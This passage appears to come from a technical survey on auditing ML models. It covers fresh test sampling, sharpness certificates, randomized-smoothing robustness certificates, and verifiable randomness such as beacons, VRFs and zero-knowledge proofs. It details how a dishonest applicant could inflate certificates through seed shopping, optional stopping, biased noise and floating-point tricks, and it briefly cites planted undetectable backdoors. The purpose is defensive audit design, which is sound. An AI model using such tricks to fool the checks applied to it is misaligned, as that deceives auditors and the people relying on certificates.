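The formula divides by two because a shift of ε in the gap requires a shift of at least ε/2 in one of the two groups. Franzese and colleagues use 7,600 checked queries, or 3,800 per group. An applicant who shifts the gap by 1 percentage point escapes detection with a probability of about 5 in a billion. The probability is about 0.007% for half a point and 0.9% for a quarter of a point. The paper also gives the 5-in-a-billion figure for 1,000 queries per group, but the formula yields about 0.7% there. The number of checks does not grow with the number of customers. The audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a simple logistic regression model.

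Live queries have the advantage of coming from the people the model affects, but the result comes only after the model has been in use for some time. Franzese and colleagues also assume that the parties do not collude and that nobody can invent customers. An applicant who could invent customers could fill the record with convenient queries.

The same sampling could in principle test robustness certificates at customers' inputs. It could not measure certified accuracy directly, for lack of labels.

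### Certificates of generalization without a test set

Fresh labelled data are expensive, so a certificate that needs no test set would be useful. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) propose one for generalization, meaning how well a model performs on data outside its training set. It builds on the observation that models tend to generalize better if small changes to their weights barely affect the training loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Researchers call such models flat and the opposite kind sharp.

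Tan and colleagues do not measure sharpness only once, because a model can sit in a small flat spot next to a steep slope. They take a short series of steps from the trained weights, each time on a random batch of training data, using an optimizer that deliberately looks for sharp directions nearby. At step t they record the sharpness sₜ and the loss Lₜ. Directional sharpness is

the standard deviation of log(sₜ²/Lₜ + c) over all steps,

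where c is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A low value means that the model stays stable during the series. In their experiments, this measure tracked generalization better than older measures of sharpness. It also flagged overfitted and deliberately manipulated models that looked fine by test accuracy.

The applicant can prove in zero knowledge that the value lies below a threshold. For VGG-11, an image network, the proof took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours for a proof of the whole training run.

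As Tan and colleagues state, the proof establishes the value but not its link to generalization. Their theorem only partly supports that link. Under its assumptions, a model near a stable minimum has bounded sharpness, and exponential growth rules out such a minimum. This does not imply that a model with a low value generalizes.

The training data is a more serious problem when the applicant is dishonest. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the data, and they exclude forged datasets from their threat model. But the attacks on audit sets that applicants know in advance relied on forged training data. Directional sharpness therefore seems useful as an additional check when the developer is merely careless, or when a trusted party vouches for the data. It can't replace fresh test points if nobody checks the data the applicant supplies. It also measures ordinary generalization,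 so it doesn't bound certified accuracy.

### Population, labels and later changes

Commit-sample-prove gives a guarantee about the distribution the auditor draws from, and someone has to choose that distribution. If the auditor draws from the records of one city hospital, the bound covers patients like those and may not apply to patients at a rural clinic. The bound also assumes independent draws. The formula counts ten scans of the same patient as ten points, although they carry less information than scans of ten different patients.

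Drawing the test points late doesn't help much if the applicant already knows the pool. Suppose the auditor waits for the commitment and then picks 10,000 images at random from a public collection of 50,000. The applicant may have trained on all 50,000. The bound then holds for the collection, but not for images outside it. The pool must contain points that the applicant has not seen, such as patient records created after the commitment.

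Franzese and colleagues point out that an auditor who supplies the data can also choose points that favour or harm a particular applicant. A relying party who does not trust the auditor needs a public description of the pool and a random draw that neither side can influence.

Accuracy and certified accuracy also depend on labels. If 3% of the auditor's labels are wrong, the measured error can be off by up to 3 percentage points, more than the 2-point margin in the example above. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error. An applicant who helps settle disputed labels after seeing the model's answers can also improve the result, so the labels should be final before the applicant sees the points. The hospital's model predicts risk, so the auditor may have to wait months to see which patients fall ill before labeling the points. A plain robustness claim needs no labels, but it also covers wrong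 predictions.

The audit alone also does not prevent the provider from swapping the model later, and proving every answer, as in the insurer example, is slow. Kang and colleagues needed between 163 seconds and 41 minutes per image, depending on network size. They therefore let the client receive all the answers first and then demand proofs for a random selection, with another deposit at stake. If 366 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the client can conclude with 95% confidence that the provider altered at most about 1% of the batch, however large it is. The proofs for the small classifier would cost about $61. An honest update also requires a new audit, because the new model does not match the old commitment.

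Even with the right population, correct labels and no swap, the bound applies only to an average. A model can have a certified accuracy of 70% overall and 0% in a group that makes up 5% of patients. An auditor can test groups separately, but the margins are wide for small groups. In the version that Luck and colleagues derive for demographic parity, the bound on the error probability is 4 · exp(−2mδ²), where m is the size of the smaller group in the sample, and a model that passes can have a true gap up to 4δ above the target. If the smaller group supplies 500 of 10,000 points and the error probability is set at 0.1%, the true gap can exceed the target by up to 36 percentage points. Drawing the same number of points from each group would narrow this margin a great deal.

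Rarer failures are harder to find this way. If a model fails on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such an input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can plant such failures, and that random spot checks will miss them.

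## What an applicant gains by running the random sampling

Randomized smoothing also requires random noise at each test point, so an applicant who draws that noise can influence the certificate even when the test points are fresh. The auditor sees only a vote count. The applicant may have picked that count from several honest runs, stopped sampling when the count was favorable, or used noise that does not follow the stated distribution.

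### Choosing among honest runs

Suppose the applicant keeps the model, the input and all settings the same and runs the procedure with k different seeds. Each run overstates the radius with a probability of at most α. All k runs avoid the error with a probability of at least (1 − α)^k, so the chance that at least one of them overstates the radius is at most

1 − (1 − α)^k.

At α = 0.001, the chance of at least one error is 1% for 10 seeds, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An applicant who reports only the best of 1,000 runs therefore cannot claim an error rate of 0.1%.

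With a large n, however, the overstatement is small. Take a point where the base classifier returns the leading class on 99.99% of noisy copies, so that the true radius is 3.72σ. Among 100,000 copies, an average of ten go to other classes. The reported radius depends on how many actually do:

| Votes for other classes | Reported radius | How often a seed gives this count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.49σ | 1 in 8 |
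| 2 | 3.69σ | 1 in 440 |
| 1 | 3.74σ | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0 | 3.81σ | 1 in 22,000 |

Only the last two rows overstate the radius, and together they account for about one seed in 2,000. Even a unanimous vote overstates it by only 2.5%. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, so 22,000 runs would take 28 days for a single image. On CIFAR-10, where they needed 15 seconds, the same number of runs would take almost four days.

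The gain is even smaller at lower vote shares. If the true share is 0.9, the best of 1,000 seeds typically overstates the radius by less than 0.1%. An applicant who selects seeds mostly recovers the safety margin that an ordinary run subtracts. Taking more samples in one honest run can also recover that margin, often with less computation. In the example above, the best of ten runs typically gives a radius of 3.59σ, while one honest run with the same total number of samples gives about 3.64σ.

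### Where seed selection pays more

An applicant gains more when n is small. With 100 samples, a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of 1.50σ. If the top class's true share of the votes is 0.9, the true radius is 1.28σ, and about one seed in 38,000 gives a unanimous vote, which overstates the radius by 17%. Trying 38,000 seeds takes about 70 minutes at the ImageNet speed.

A tighter statistical bound can make the problem worse. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that the usual Clopper–Pearson bound is too cautious at high vote shares. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, it can never overstate a share above about 0.93. The paper's improved version removes this excess caution by drawing one extra random number W between 0 and 1. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound on the share becomes (α/W)^(1/n), or 1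 if W is at most α. If the draws are honest, the error rate is exactly α, and no other valid bound is tighter.

But a bound of 1 gives an unlimited radius. Suppose a point has a true share of 0.99 and a true radius of 2.33σ. With 100 samples, the standard bound never gives a radius above 1.50σ, so no seed can make it overstate the true radius. With the improved bound, about one seed in 2,700 gives an unlimited radius. Voráček's theorem is sound, but it assumes that W is drawn honestly, so the improved bound is a poor choice when the applicant draws W.

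A long list of test points also gives the applicant more chances to obtain false certificates. In an honest run over 10,000 points, at most ten on average receive a certificate that they should not have. If the applicant may pick a separate seed for each point and tries 1,000 for each, the 63% limit on the chance of a false certificate applies to every point that lacks the required robustness. With 0.63 in place of α, the correction that Cohen and colleagues derived for certified accuracy turns a reported 49% into a lower bound below zero. The real damage is probably much smaller, because only points whose true radius is just below the required one have a realistic chance of passing. Requiring one seed for the whole list reduces it further, since the applicant would then need good luck at many points in the same run.

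Each combination of settings also counts as an attempt, so an applicant who tries three noise levels, five versions of a model and ten seeds has made 150 attempts. If the applicant wrote down all 150 combinations beforehand, the chance that at least one of them overstates the radius at a given point can reach 14%. The formula with k does not cover an applicant who looks at which noisy copies the model gets wrong, trains it further and certifies it again with the same noise. The model may then have fitted those particular 100,000 noise vectors, just as it can fit test points the applicant knows in advance, so the votes are no longer good evidence of how it handles fresh noise.

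### Stopping when the count looks good

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds only if the applicant fixes the sample size before looking at the votes. Sampling takes a lot of computation, but the applicant can't reduce it by stopping early at easy points and continuing at hard ones. Voráček notes that someone who finds that 100,000 samples were not enough has already used up the allowed failure probability α and can't run another test.

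The running vote share drifts above and below the true share as votes come in. At any single moment, the bound is too high with probability at most α, but someone who checks after every vote and stops at the best moment has many chances to catch it when it is too high. For a true share near one half, a normal approximation puts the chance that the bound is too high at least once between the 100th and the 100,000th vote at roughly 3%, or 30 times α. With unlimited sampling, this is certain to happen eventually, because the largest upward swings shrink slightly more slowly than the bound's safety margin. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the swings shrink in proportion to √(log log t / t) after t votes, while the margin shrinks in proportion to √(1/t).

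An applicant may stop sampling early without intending to cheat. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes a method that uses a small first batch of votes to decide how many more samples each input gets. If that batch also counts towards the final vote, the sample size depends on the votes, and the standard bound no longer strictly applies. A similar problem can arise when the smoothed model is in use. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies each. A programmer might reasonably make the software retry after an abstention, but each retry adds another chance of up to α of returning a wrong class.

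Voráček repairs the bound with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true share is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds no matter when or why someone stops sampling. Voráček constructs such sequences in two ways.

The simpler method checks the votes only when their number reaches a power of two, and allots an error of α/(k(k + 1)) to the k-th check. These errors add up to at most α, however many checks there are. After 131,072 unanimous votes, the radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a bound with that sample size fixed in advance. Being able to stop at any check therefore reduces the radius by about 4% in this case.

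The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each possible vote share p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. The gambler divides the money between the two outcomes according to the votes seen so far. After t votes, the gambler's wealth is the product over all votes of

q/p for a vote for the class, and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for any other vote,

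where q is the gambler's estimate of the share just before that vote. If p is the true share, the game is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Any p against which the gambler has turned one unit into 1,000 can therefore be ruled out at α = 0.001. With unanimous votes, this method needs 13 of them to rule out a share of one half, while a fixed-size bound needs 10.

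Sequential bounds also save a lot of computation. To decide whether CIFAR-10 images were robust at a radius of 0.5, Voráček's betting method used 531 samples on average. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four preset sample sizes and splits α evenly between them, used 1,976. The usual number is 100,000. These savings apply to a yes-or-no decision at a preset radius, not to finding the largest radius that can be certified for a point. They may matter for audits, because an auditor who needs only a few hundred samples per point has less reason to leave the sampling to the applicant.

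A confidence sequence covers a single stream of votes and must include every vote in it. If the applicant abandons a stream and restarts with a new seed, that is another attempt, and the formula with k applies again.

### Noise from another distribution

So far we have assumed that the noise follows the stated Gaussian distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the votes are independent and that each one's chance of going to the leading class equals that class's share under this noise. If the noise follows another distribution, the votes measure the share under that distribution instead. The bound may be valid for that share, but the radius formula needs the share under the Gaussian noise.

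Suppose the class has a true share of 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.25σ, and wrong noise raises the measured share to 0.7. The reported radius will then be about 0.52σ. More samples do not help, because they only narrow the estimate around 0.7. Lowering α does not help either, because it reduces the risk of an unlucky sample, and this error is the same in every sample.

Dependent noise also invalidates the bound. If a faulty generator repeats the same 1,000 noise vectors 100 times, the report lists 100,000 votes but contains the information of only 1,000. If the votes are unanimous, the formula gives a radius of 3.81σ, but 1,000 votes justify only 2.46σ. An applicant who can freely choose the noise vectors can produce almost any vote count the model can give, even without a faulty generator.

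Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that a compromised generator could inflate some certified radii by up to 81 times, and that standard randomness tests at their default settings could miss the compromise. Factors this large are easiest to reach where the true radius is almost zero. For example, a point with a true share of 0.505 has a radius of 0.013σ, and a measured share of 0.7 multiplies that by about 42. But even a factor of two matters to a party relying on the stated radius.

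Dahiya and colleagues concluded that machine learning needs its own standards for randomness. Cryptographers mainly want numbers that an opponent cannot predict, whereas smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution. A generator can produce excellent random bits, but the noise will still be bad if the software converts them into Gaussian values incorrectly. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want official test suites to cover the distributions that machine learning uses, with sample sizes of around 100,000 for Gaussian noise. They also want evaluators to treat the conversion as part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that nobody checks separately but that must work correctly for a certificate to be true.

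### What randomness tests can show

The tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the official description, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) wrote that no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator for a particular use. NIST (2022) later decided to revise the document and reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. In May 2026 the 2010 version was still in place, marked for revision. Riesinger and Fuß (2025) found imprecise constants, wrong example calculations and software bugs in the test suite.

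NIST has made more progress on how to build generators. Its *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025) is part of a series on producing high-quality random bits for cryptographic and other uses. But someone still has to check the Gaussian noise that software makes from those bits.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined 13 machine learning frameworks and libraries in *One RNG to Rule Them All*. To their knowledge, none runs its random number generators through a full set of statistical tests, and only a few test any of the distributions they produce. Default seeds also vary. One version of Keras, a programming interface for neural networks, always uses the same text as its seed, while the JAX framework leaves the seed to the user.

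Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that replaces unsafe generators or tests random numbers while a program runs. In a training run with differential privacy, replacing the generators added 16.5% to the running time. Testing was slower. One pass through the training data took 55 seconds without the tool, 571 seconds when training waited for every test, and 108 seconds when the tool tested only every tenth sequence in parallel. Each test uses only 100 numbers, so for continuous distributions it raises a warning only if the observed cumulative distribution differs from the expected one by at least about 16 percentage points somewhere. With the 100,000 numbers that Dahiya and colleagues suggest, the same test would raise a warning at a difference of half a percentage point.

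Newer measurements from differential privacy, which also relies on added noise, show that tests can miss flaws in a random source. Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, degraded a good random source in controlled steps and ran a million queries at each step. Their tests on the resulting noise reliably detected the change with about one bit in every 8 to 16 altered, but with one bit in 64 altered, the tests could not distinguish the source from a good one.

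Failing a test does not prove that a guarantee is broken, either. Two heavily altered sources failed every test, but only one violated the privacy bound. Even the best source failed one test at first, because the test's formula was inaccurate at two points of the distribution. Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues also found that an ordinary cryptographic generator did as well as a quantum device. This result is more convincing because three of the four researchers are affiliated with the company that developed the device. They studied simple counting queries, so their thresholds do not apply directly to smoothing.

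These tests can help an honest user notice a faulty or compromised library, but an auditor cannot rely on them, because an applicant who controls the machine can switch them off or run them on different numbers from those in the certificate. The tests also cannot detect seed selection, because every run the applicant chose from used a sound generator.

### What can be priced into α

An auditor can correct for seed selection if the number of attempts has a known limit. Running each of k attempts at an error rate of α/k keeps the overall error rate at or below α, by the union bound. The table shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote can then certify for an overall α of 0.001.

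| Attempts covered | Error rate per run | Largest radius with n = 100,000 | Largest radius with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.64σ | 1.13σ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹² | 3.45σ | 0.70σ |

With 100,000 samples, allowing for a billion attempts reduces the largest radius by less than a tenth, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' observation that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α. The auditor doesn't need to know how many seeds the applicant tried, as long as the auditor prescribes the generator and all other settings and accepts only seeds between one and a billion, the range from which the TensorFlow version of Keras draws its default seed. With 100 samples, allowing for a billion attempts reduces the radius by more than half.

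The auditor can correct for other choices in the same way. If the applicant may choose among ten noise levels from a list written in advance, the auditor divides α by ten again. A confidence sequence corrects for the choice of when to stop sampling.

The billion-seed calculation assumes that each seed's output is a fresh draw, independent of the model. This assumption fails if the applicant can adapt the model to the generator's output, so the applicant must commit to the model before anyone can know the noise. No value of α protects against an applicant who supplies the noise, or the extra number W in Voráček's improved bound. The auditor therefore has to use randomness that neither side can influence and check that the reported votes came from it.

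## Randomness that neither side can steer

A certificate that rests on random sampling needs a seed that nobody can bias and that nobody can predict when the applicant fixes the model. Anyone must be able to check later that it was the right seed, and it must be provable that the noise behind the reported votes comes from it. The test points, the noise level σ, the sample size n and the error rate α must also be final before the seed appears. Otherwise, an applicant who knows the noise could adjust any of them to suit it.

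### Why the seed must come last

Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured the effect of this order in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, a paper on hardware benchmarks. To check a computer's claimed product C of two large matrices A and B without repeating the multiplication, they pick a random vector x, called a probe, and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is right, the two agree up to rounding. If C is wrong, one probe misses the error with probability at most one half, and k probes all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For d × d matrices, each probe takes about d² operations, compared with about d³ for the multiplication.

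The check has to tolerate rounding errors, so a slightly wrong product can pass. When the producer of C did not know the probe, the error that could pass was at most 0.1% of the output at 16-bit precision and 0.5% at 8-bit precision. When the producer knew the probe, there was no limit, and a product with an error of 50% passed. Comparing machines did not help, because all four machines had the same wrong result and all passed. Alpay and Başaran then computed the probe from a hash of the claimed product, so that changing the product also changes the probe. With this probe, the check rejected the wrong result on all four machines.

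As with the probe, an applicant who knows the noise in randomized smoothing in advance can fit the model to it.

### A seed from the auditor

In the simplest arrangement, the applicant commits to the model and the auditor then replies with a seed. The applicant cannot influence the seed, but can run the procedure, withdraw if the result is unfavourable, and apply again to get a new seed. The auditor can count these attempts, at least the ones it handles itself.

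An auditor can also try many seeds without anyone noticing and keep one that gives the result they want, whether that is a pass or a fail. An auditor who wants the applicant to pass can even reveal the seed before the applicant commits to the model. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out that in one evaluation scheme where the auditor supplies the randomness, third parties cannot re-check the selection.

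### Shares from both sides

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, let both sides contribute to the seed:

1. The applicant picks a random number k and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
2. The auditor picks a random number r and sends it to the applicant, together with a signature that covers both r and the commitment.
3. The seed is s = k ⊕ r, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

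If at least one share is uniformly random and independent of the other, every value of s is equally likely. The commitment prevents the applicant from waiting for r and then choosing the k that produces a desired seed. The auditor cannot steer the result either, because k is still hidden when the auditor picks r. The signature lets the applicant prove later that r came from the auditor.

The applicant learns s first, so it can run the whole procedure and drop out if the result is bad. Each aborted session gives the applicant one more fairly drawn seed, but the applicant can't choose what that seed is. An auditor who has signed shares in 100 sessions has given out 100 valid seeds, and so needs to record which session counts. The auditor gains nothing by aborting, since k remains unknown. If the two collude, they can produce any seed they like, and a relying party could not tell.

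Shamsabadi and colleagues designed this exchange for training with differential privacy, where the noise must stay secret because anyone who knows it can subtract it. Smoothing noise doesn't need to stay secret, so the applicant can reveal k once r has arrived, and anyone can then recompute the seed.

### A public beacon

A randomness beacon publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. NIST runs one that releases 512 bits a minute. In a NIST proposal that *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes, someone first publishes a statement S and later computes the seed as

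Hash(S ‖ R),

where R is a later beacon value and ‖ joins the two. For a robustness certificate, S would contain the commitment to the model, the test points and all settings. The idea has older precedents. RFC 3797, a procedure for choosing committee members at random, requires a published pool of candidates before the announced random inputs exist. Election auditors likewise draw ballots from a list that officials fixed before the draw. A beacon value could also pick the test points from a public pool, in place of the auditor.

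Neither the applicant nor the auditor can bias R, and anyone can recompute the seed. The applicant can still let a statement lapse after seeing the result and publish another. Because S goes into the hash, the applicant can also publish many slightly different statements for the same beacon value and get a different seed from each. But every attempt leaves a published statement, so a relying party can count the attempts if all statements have to go into one public log.

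The beacon's operator has more power. An operator who reveals R early gives the applicant the same advantage as the producer who knew the probe. An operator who can discard values can keep drawing until one suits the applicant. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) notes that beacons generally cannot prove that a value is fresh if the entire committee running them is corrupt. One remedy is to combine several sources with ⊕, which gives a uniform result as long as at least one source is honest and independent of the others. The sources should commit to their values before any are published, because otherwise the last one to publish could choose its value after seeing the others. *Verifiable Random Sampling* instead builds on certified randomness, a protocol in which a quantum computer produces bits along with evidence that they came from a random process.

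### A verifiable random function

A verifiable random function (VRF) has a secret key for computing outputs and a public key for checking them. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) defines it so that the holder of the secret key can compute, from an input x, an output y and a proof that y is correct. Nobody without the secret key can predict y before the holder releases it. The function must also have unique provability, which means that nobody can prove two different outputs for the same input and public key, even if the key was generated dishonestly.

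Suppose the auditor registers a public key in advance and generates the seed by applying the function to the applicant's model commitment. The applicant cannot predict the seed. Only one output passes the check, which anyone can repeat, so the auditor cannot choose among seeds. The auditor can still refuse to answer or, in collusion with the applicant, disclose outputs early. The applicant can also retry by submitting a new commitment.

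An applicant who holds the secret key can compute outputs long before committing to a model, so the input must include a fresh number from the auditor or a beacon. Unique provability also doesn't prevent the applicant from crafting a key whose outputs are biased in the applicant's favour. Giunta and Stewart introduced unbiasable VRFs to rule this out and proved that several existing constructions are unbiasable.

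*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a verifiable random function (VRF) to select batches of training data, so that a trainer cannot choose favourable ones. It lets the trainer generate the random values at any time beforehand. This would be too early for a robustness certificate, because the applicant could still fit the model to the noise.

*Verifiable Dropout* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a digital signature in place of a VRF. The trainer signs a description of the training step, which includes a fresh number from the auditor, and hashes the signature to obtain the seed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a standardized VRF. With their signature scheme, Ed25519, a dishonest trainer can depart from the standard signing procedure and create more than one valid signature for the same message, each of which would give a different seed. A VRF with unique provability prevents this.

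### A seed hashed from the model commitment

The simplest option is for the applicant to hash the model commitment and the settings and use the result as the seed, which requires neither an auditor nor a beacon. Changing the model changes the commitment and therefore the noise, so the applicant cannot fit the model to the noise. The fix for the matrix check used the same idea.

However, the applicant can retry in private, because a commitment contains a random string and every new string gives a new seed for the same model. The applicant can discard any number of bad runs, and the report will contain only the final run.

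*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a hashed seed for training with differential privacy. The trainer picks a number k, and the seed is k ⊕ h, where h is a hash of the commitment to k, the training step, the batch and the committed dataset. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that the seed is indistinguishable from a uniformly random one if k is random. They also argue that the trainer cannot search for a favourable seed, because the commitment binds k. But the commitment binds k only once someone else has seen it, and the trainer can try many values before then. Abdolmaleki and colleagues address this risk with a public log of the initial commitment, a beacon value in the hash, and a limit of one proof per declared training run. These measures look necessary if the trainer may be dishonest.

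### Lowering α to pay for retries

Someone can retry under every option, so the auditor can divide α in advance by a large number of attempts, as with seed selection. To allow a million attempts at an overall error rate of 0.001, each run must use α = 10⁻⁹. With n = 100,000 and a unanimous vote, the lower bound on the vote share is then (10⁻⁹)^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99979, and the radius falls from 3.81σ to about 3.53σ. The table shows the effect on other runs.

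| Noisy copies | Votes for other classes | Radius at α = 10⁻³ | Radius at α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 3.81σ | 3.53σ |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2.29σ | 2.26σ |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.46σ | 2.04σ |
| 100 | 0 | 1.50σ | 0.89σ |

A unanimous vote among 300,000 copies would restore the full 3.81σ.

A million attempts is a generous allowance for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, so a million runs on a single image would take one machine about three and a half years. An applicant who has many machines and abandons bad runs early needs far less time, so an auditor may prefer a larger allowance for small models.

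If the seed is a hash of the commitment, the correction also covers an applicant who changes the model between attempts, because each new model gets fresh noise.

Alpay and Başaran's hashed probe needs a similar allowance. Some of their demonstrations use eight probes, which limit the miss probability to 1 in 256. That is too weak against a producer who can try thousands of slightly different products offline. Thirty probes would lower the bound to just under 10⁻⁹.

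### From the seed to the noise

An honest seed helps only if the auditor also prescribes how to turn it into Gaussian noise. Shamsabadi and colleagues expand the seed into uniform random numbers with the cipher AES-128. They then apply the Box–Muller transform, which turns two uniform numbers u₁ and u₂ into two independent Gaussian values:

z₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂), z₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) · sin(2πu₂).

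This leaves the applicant no choice. The formulas are exact for real numbers, but computers round, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues include the numerical precision in the statement the trainer has to prove. The trainer then cannot change the precision later, but the rounding errors remain.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate even when the seed is chosen honestly. The theorem behind the certificate relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlapping, so that the votes at one image give information about the votes at the other. When a computer adds noise to a pixel and rounds the sum, the result can retain traces of the original. Voráček and Hein estimate that many CIFAR-10 photographs have a neighbour, at most two brightness steps away in every coordinate, whose noisy copies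 barely overlap with the photograph's own. A noisy copy of the photograph has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of that neighbour.

Researchers constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Building it required knowing the images in advance. The flaw it exploited made no substantial difference in the ordinary networks they tested, but they warn that a malicious company could use the flaw to obtain false certificates on a leaked test set.

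Their remedy samples the noisy pixel directly instead of adding noise to it:

1. Round every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step, and treat the rounding as part of the base classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for this one.
2. Compute the probability of each rounded value. For a pixel with value x, the probability of the whole number a is Φ((a + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − x)/σ), with σ measured in brightness steps. The two ends of the allowed range take up the remaining tails.
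3. Draw a uniformly random 64-bit whole number and look up which rounded value it corresponds to in a table of these probabilities.

Software can compute the table once, to any precision. An error can then occur only if the 64-bit number falls too close to a boundary in the table to determine the value. The probability that this happens for any of the 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image is below 4 in a million. The software can also detect such a copy and count it as a vote against the class. The only remaining assumption is a source of fair coin tosses, which a seed that neither side can steer should provide.

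On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the sound method changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius and noise level in the main comparison. It raised the time per image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. The method suits images because their pixels already take whole-number values, but other inputs need more work.

### Reusing the same noise

The increase in time is small only because Voráček and Hein draw 100,000 sets of noise once and reuse them for every image. With fresh noise for each image, certification took 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per image, it took 129 seconds instead of 8.67.

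With shared noise, each certificate is still wrong with probability at most α, but the errors are no longer independent, which matters for a claim about the whole list. At α = 0.001, the average number of false certificates among 10,000 points is at most ten whether the noise is shared or separate. With separate noise, the number in any one run will rarely be far above ten. With shared noise, all 10,000 certificates could in principle be false in one run out of 1,000 and none in the other 999.

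The correction that lowered Cohen and colleagues' 49% to about 48% therefore does not apply to shared noise. Markov's inequality still applies, so the probability that a share q or more of the certificates is false is at most α/q. For 99.9% confidence at α = 0.001, this gives q = 1, which is no useful limit. At the same confidence, α = 10⁻⁶ limits the false share to 0.1%.

An auditor can also require that all certificates be true at once. The union bound does not need independence, so α = 10⁻⁷ is enough for 10,000 points at an overall error rate of 0.001. The largest radius is then 3.60σ. Allowing for a million attempts as well requires α = 10⁻¹³, which reduces the largest radius to 3.43σ.

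Shared noise may also make choosing a favorable seed more effective, since noise vectors that suit one image may suit similar images too. The auditor can avoid this by specifying a single seed for the list and deriving separate noise for each point from the seed and the point's number.

### Proving that the votes came from the noise

A valid seed does not show that the applicant used it. Lee and colleagues point out that someone can present a correct proof of a VRF's random output while applying different randomness. If the weights are public, anyone can regenerate the noise and recount the votes, but if they are secret, the applicant has to prove that the calculation was done correctly.

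Lee and colleagues do this for dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. They expand the seed with a hash function and use whole-number comparisons to decide which parts to switch off, so that different computers get the same result. The trainer runs this step in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that it ran the program correctly. The auditor receives hashes of the random selection and of the output, but not the network's internal values. The check caught every attempt to replace the seed, misstate the dropout rate or alter the internal values. Although it covers only the dropout step, producing the proofs slowed training so much that Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random subset of steps.

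*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) tests robustness by using verifiable randomness to generate inputs and proving in zero knowledge how the network responds to them. This avoids the heavy computation of exact verification. In tests on small synthetic networks, the system distinguished fair models from unfair ones, and the time to check a proof stayed constant.

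Sampling of this kind supports a weaker claim than local robustness. If the prediction stays the same at 1,000 random points in a ball, then with 99.9% confidence it changes on less than 0.7% of the ball. An attacker needs only one point where it changes. For random samples to give a guarantee against attackers, the applicant would have to draw Gaussian noise, prove the vote count and deploy the smoothed classifier.

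Proving 100,000 votes for a single test point would take about six months, even at Kang and colleagues' fastest time of 163 seconds per image. Proving 531 votes, the average that Voráček's sequential method needed on CIFAR-10, would take about a day.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a lower-overhead method for training with differential privacy. A protected area of the processor, which the trainer cannot tamper with, monitors training on ordinary graphics chips and generates evidence that the trainer followed the rules. The added overhead is modest, but the auditor has to trust the hardware.

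### Honest noise on the applicant's data

Confidential-DPproof covers a complete training run. At each step, the applicant limits the influence of every training record to a fixed size, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that size and updates the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the applicant followed these steps as agreed and that the noise came from the joint seed. To keep the proof manageable, Shamsabadi and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on features from an existing network. It reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 100 hours.

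The certificate gives ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^0.55 ≈ 1.73, apart from the small allowance δ. According to Abdolmaleki and colleagues, only the auditor can check this proof, so a relying party has to trust the auditor. Anyone can check a VeriDP proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds.

Shamsabadi and colleagues shuffle the data and divide it into batches, as is common in practice, but the formula for ε assumes that each record enters a batch by an independent random draw. They acknowledge this small mismatch, which they could fix with negligible overhead.

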